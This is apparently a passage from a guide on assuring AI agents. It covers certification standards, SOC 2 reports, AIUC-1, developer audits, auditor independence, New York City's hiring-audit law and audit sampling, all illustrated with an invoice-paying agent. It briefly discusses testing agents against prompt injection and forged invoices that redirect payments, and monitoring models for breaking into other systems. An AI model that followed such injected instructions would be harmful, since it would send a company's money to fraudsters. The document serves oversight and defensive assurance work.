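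Certifiers have their own standard, ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, which covers matters such as auditors' competence and how long an audit should take. National accreditation bodies check whether certifiers are fit to do the work. According to the audit firm Sensiba, the US body ANAB granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024, about ten months before ISO/IEC 42006 was published. Firms are still gaining accreditation, and O'Bannon (2026), in *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard*, reports one case in July 2026. Certifiers can issue certificates without accreditation, so a buyer should look for the accreditation body's mark.

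### SOC 2 reports and their proposed AI criteria

Software vendors often answer security questions with a SOC 2 report, which licensed accountants write under the standards of the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA). Every report must cover security, and it may also cover availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. For the invoice agent, processing integrity matters at least as much as security, because it covers whether processing is complete, accurate and authorised. A buyer should check whether the vendor included it.

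A Type 1 report gives an opinion on how the vendor designed its controls as of one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether those controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months, and lists the accountant's tests and their results. Only a Type 2 report could show the buyer that an unauthorised person changed the payment rules in April.

The vendor writes the description of the system and selects the controls, so a SOC 2 report can be accurate and still not cover AI. The AICPA is trying to change this with a draft update to the criteria. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the draft adds "points of focus" on topics including AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning, training data and automated decisions. The AICPA is accepting comments until 15 January 2027. If it approves the draft, the new criteria will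 apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, though accountants may use them earlier.

Under the existing criteria, points of focus are guidance on how to meet a criterion, and an accountant need not test each one. If that stays the same, a clean report in 2028 will not prove that anyone tested the agent with a forged invoice. A separate proposal, which O'Bannon (2026) covers in *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*, concerns how the vendor describes the audited system. It could be just as useful, because buyers learn from the description whether the report covers the agent.

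### AIUC-1 and the company behind it

AIUC-1 comes closest to what the invoice agent's owner wants, because it was written for agents and includes tests of what they do. It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. According to a notice from Schellman, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) developed it with the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance and the US research organisation MITRE. AIUC updates the standard every quarter.

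KPMG (2026) reports that its certified platform, aIQ Capture, went through more than 900 technical tests for risks including hallucinations, unsafe content and prompt injection. That is far more than most buyers could run, but the total is spread across several risks. If 100 of the tests were prompt injections and the agent resisted all of them, the success rate of such attacks could plausibly be as high as 3%. A buyer should ask how many tests covered each risk, and whether any test included an attempt to redirect a payment.

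Bramwell (2026), in *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*, reports that BlackLine described itself in November as the first agentic financial operations platform certified to the AIUC-1 standard. A month earlier, the AICPA and AIUC had announced a joint offering that combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification, including quarterly retests. The two complement each other because, for the invoice agent, an accountant could establish that only two named employees were able to confirm bank details all year, while testers checked how the agent responds to a convincing forgery. But if the builder releases a new version every two weeks, about six versions will come out between retests.

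Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the two organizations call their offering the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The word "independent" needs qualification, because AIUC also sells insurance for AI agents. This could make its standard stricter, since an insurer loses money when an agent it covers fails. But AIUC also needs customers, and fewer would apply for a certificate that few agents could earn. Which effect is stronger depends on contracts that buyers don't normally see. A buyer should ask which firm ran the tests, whether AIUC insures the vendor, and whether the policy would pay if the agent sent money to a fraudster. If the policy excludes that loss, AIUC has no financial reason as an insurer to test thoroughly for that failure.

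### What a CE marking means

Under the EU AI Act, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself for most Annex III uses, including recruitment. The provider of a screening agent checks its quality management system, examines its technical documentation, and confirms that the design process and monitoring plan match that documentation. It then signs a declaration and adds the CE marking. Outside assessors, called notified bodies, mainly assess some biometric systems and AI that forms part of products such as medical devices.

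An employer who sees a CE marking on a screening agent knows that the vendor has taken legal responsibility for a claim of compliance. The marking carries more weight than a marketing claim because authorities can demand the documents and impose fines if the claim is wrong. It isn't evidence of an audit, since the vendor may have been the only one to assess the agent.

### Audits of the developers that make the models

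No audit of the invoice agent will examine the internal workings of its hosted model. The company has to rely on audits of the model's developer for that, and such audits are only beginning.

Illinois has gone furthest by requiring frontier developers to have independent audits every year under SB 315. The law also sets rules for access, retention and publication, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Morrison Foerster's lawyers call it the first state law of its kind and say the audits start in 2028. The company with the invoice agent may then be able to read what an auditor concluded about its model provider. But the law focuses on catastrophic risks, so the audit probably won't cover forged invoices.

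The federal government has relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it has four layers:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including whether it breaks into other systems
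- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes the problems

The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding". The companies were already taking or had promised some of these measures (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

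At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire their external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim to" have a board committee review compliance by the January date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A developer can meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The auditors may also arrive a month before the company has standards for them to audit against.

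Deployers will need a way to tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels. Brundage leads AVERI, an AI auditing research institute. At level 1, which the paper describes as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the developer tells them and can mainly assess a particular system. At level 2, they use more non-public information, rely less on the developer's statements and look more broadly at the company. At level 4, they could rule out significant deception by the developer. The paper recommends level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. It says levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet.

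For the invoice agent's owner, the most useful part of Brundage and colleagues' proposal is that each finding should come with its assumptions and lapse automatically when they no longer hold. If the provider replaces the hosted model, a conclusion about the old model's resistance to prompt injection should lapse that day. A conclusion about how the provider's board handles incidents could last until the next annual review.

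### Who pays and who qualifies

In most audits, the audited company chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

The best evidence that it matters who chooses and pays the auditor comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Some plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in the second group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the legal limit, and the plants in that group reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the payment alone contributed.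 Smoke measurements are also far easier to repeat than assessments of an AI model.

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Garcia and Siegel Singh, Federation of American Scientists, 2026) recommends a similar arrangement, in which a federal clearinghouse would accredit AI auditors, collect fees from companies and assign auditors neutrally. The fees would be opt-in, which could be a weakness, since a developer with something to hide might stay out.

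Auditors' concern for their reputations is commonly cited as a safeguard, but it does not always prevent bad audits. Transparency Coalition cites the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's books, but only after Enron's investors had lost their money. This safeguard is also less effective in a new field, where few auditors have established reputations.

In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and practitioners signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. They accept that evaluators may work inside AI companies, but say their pay should not depend on what they find. Evaluators should also keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the developer, be protected from retaliatory lawsuits, and keep their funding after an unflattering report. Rajiv Dattani, a co-founder of AIUC, is among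 the signatories. The letter addresses frontier developers, not vendors of invoice agents, but an evaluator that also insured the company it was assessing would seem to breach the condition on other business.

Who may call themselves an AI auditor is just as unsettled. Desai objects that the White House accord doesn't define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter entry rules, but the gap is real, because a developer could hire the firm that designed its controls and still claim to have an external auditor.

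Some US states have begun to regulate AI auditors. California's AB 1405 creates a state registry and bans unregistered people and companies from conducting AI audits, while SB 813 sets up working groups on standards. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing. Brundage and colleagues want a body to supervise AI auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of US public companies. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* from DSIT, the British government's technology department, lists skills and access to information among the market's main difficulties, and a registry won't solve these.

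### How much the auditor needs to see

The signatories of the open letter want evaluators to have the same access as a developer's senior risk staff, except to data belonging to customers and other third parties. Brundage and colleagues would vary access with the audit's scope and assurance level, and would include model internals, training processes, governance records and staff interviews.

The industry argues for limits on the grounds of secrecy, cost and the immaturity of the methods. The secrecy argument has some force, because leaking a model or an unpatched vulnerability could do more damage than the audit prevents. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details should stay confidential, and propose letting a few auditors read the most sensitive material on the developer's premises under a strict agreement, much as companies already do with financial auditors and potential buyers.

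The largest developers spend billions on computing, so cost is a weak reason for them to object to an independent audit, but a vendor with 20 employees has a better case. Desai warns that an assurance process too expensive for small firms would leave gaps across the market. Small vendors also sell invoice agents, so a buyer who demands every certificate may be left with only two large suppliers.

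The hardest objection to answer is that assessment methods are immature. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. Full access doesn't help an auditor who has no valid test. But developers use many of the same methods on themselves, so immature methods are a reason to trust all assessments less, including the developers' own. The Frontier Model Forum takes the more moderate position that outside assessments can complement a developer's internal work but not replace it, because internal teams know their systems better. An outside auditor could agree and still insist on seeing the internal teams' findings.

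The company can settle most of this in the contract for its own audit. The contract should fix the fee in advance, let the auditor choose which payments to examine, and allow the company to correct factual errors but not change the conclusions. The board should also hear directly from any auditor who resigns or loses the contract.

### How New York City's audit law fared

New York City's Local Law 144, which has required audits of some hiring tools since July 2023, offers early evidence of what happens when audits become compulsory. Within the year before using a covered tool, an employer must have an independent auditor test it for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must also publish a summary and notify applicants.

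The auditor's main calculation is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If the screening agent shortlisted 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women would be 0.7. Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish that figure. It sets no minimum and doesn't require the employer to stop using the tool, but other laws against discrimination still apply.

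In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students look for the required documents on the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. These numbers don't prove that the other employers broke the law, because the law covers only tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. If a report is missing, an outsider can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, believes its tool isn't covered, or is ignoring the law.

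The city's enforcement didn't resolve the uncertainty. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city department responsible for enforcement. The department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same 32. The department had received only two complaints in about two years, which is unsurprising because applicants rarely know that a tool has rejected them.

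The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) concludes that the law seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Employers who expected a bad result also had a reason to decide that their tool wasn't covered. A law could easily avoid part of this problem by requiring every employer above a certain size to state publicly whether it uses such a tool, which would make a missing audit report informative. A company can do the same with its vendors by asking each for an audit report or a signed statement that none exists.

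### How many records an auditor has to check

Auditors rarely read every record. For a control that operates many times a day, they often check between 25 and 60 examples. Suppose 2% of the invoice agent's payments broke company policy, which would be 800 of its 40,000 payments a year. By the same formula as for failed red-team attempts, the chance that a random sample of 60 contains no violation is:

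0.98^60 = 0.30

In about three audits out of ten, the auditor would find nothing wrong. The table gives the probability of this for other sample sizes and violation rates.

| Payments that break policy | Sample of 25 | Sample of 60 | Sample of 150 | Sample of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 88% | 74% | 47% | 22% |
| 2% | 60% | 30% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 28% | 5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

A clean sample of 60 is therefore decent evidence that the violation rate is below 5%, but it could easily miss a rate of 0.5%, which would still mean 200 violating payments a year. The company should tell the auditor which rate it would consider unacceptable so the auditor can choose the sample size.

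If an auditor finds one violation in a sample of 60 payments, that suggests a rate of about 1.7%, or 670 payments a year, but with a sample this small the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 3,600. Correcting that one payment is therefore not enough, because the purpose of the sample was to estimate how many violations there are among all the payments.

A random sample of all records will often miss rare violations that occur in one place. Suppose employees skip the phone call for eight of the 400 payments a year that go to new or changed accounts. A random sample of 60 from all 40,000 payments has only about a 1% chance of including at least one of the eight. If the auditor draws the 60 from those 400 payments instead, the chance rises to about 73%. Reading all 400 would cover all eight.

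Some rules don't require a sample. A short program can check all 40,000 payments against the 5,000-euro limit and the list of approved accounts. The auditor can then spend the time saved on questions that require reading, such as whether an invoice matches its order.

The list the auditor samples from matters as much as the size of the sample. If the list comes from the agent's own log, the auditor can never select a payment missing from the log, so the auditor should use the bank's records.

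### Reading the report

Suppose a vendor offers the company a ready-made invoice agent in December 2026 and sends a Type 2 SOC 2 report with a favourable opinion. The opinion is a page or two long, but the company needs the details behind it.

| What to look for | What the report contains | What the buyer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The vendor's invoice platform, security only | Ask for evidence that payments are accurate and authorised |
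| Exclusions | The hosted model and the payment provider | Ask for those companies' own reports |
| Exceptions | For 2 of 60 changes to payment rules, no record of approval | Find out what the changes did |
| Date | 1 January to 30 June 2026 | Ask what has changed since June |
| Version tested | Version 3.1 of the agent | Compare it with the version on sale, 3.4 |

The exceptions, or failed tests, deserve the most attention because an accountant can give a favourable opinion despite a few of them. If the vendor responds to an exception by saying it "reminded staff of the procedure", the buyer should ask whether anyone checked again later. The buyer should also ask what any unapproved changes did, since they might have corrected a spelling mistake or raised the payment limit.

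A SOC 2 report may not mention the agent's version, since SOC 2 concerns controls over a whole system. The buyer then doesn't know whether, for example, version 3.4 with its new memory function existed during the audit period. Vendors sometimes write a letter stating that nothing important has changed since that period ended. The letter isn't audit evidence, because it comes from the vendor rather than the auditor.

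Many SOC 2 reports also list controls that the customer is expected to operate, and the vendor's own controls may depend on them. In this case, the list might include phoning suppliers to confirm new bank details. If nobody at the company makes those calls, the accountant's favourable opinion offers little protection against a forged invoice.
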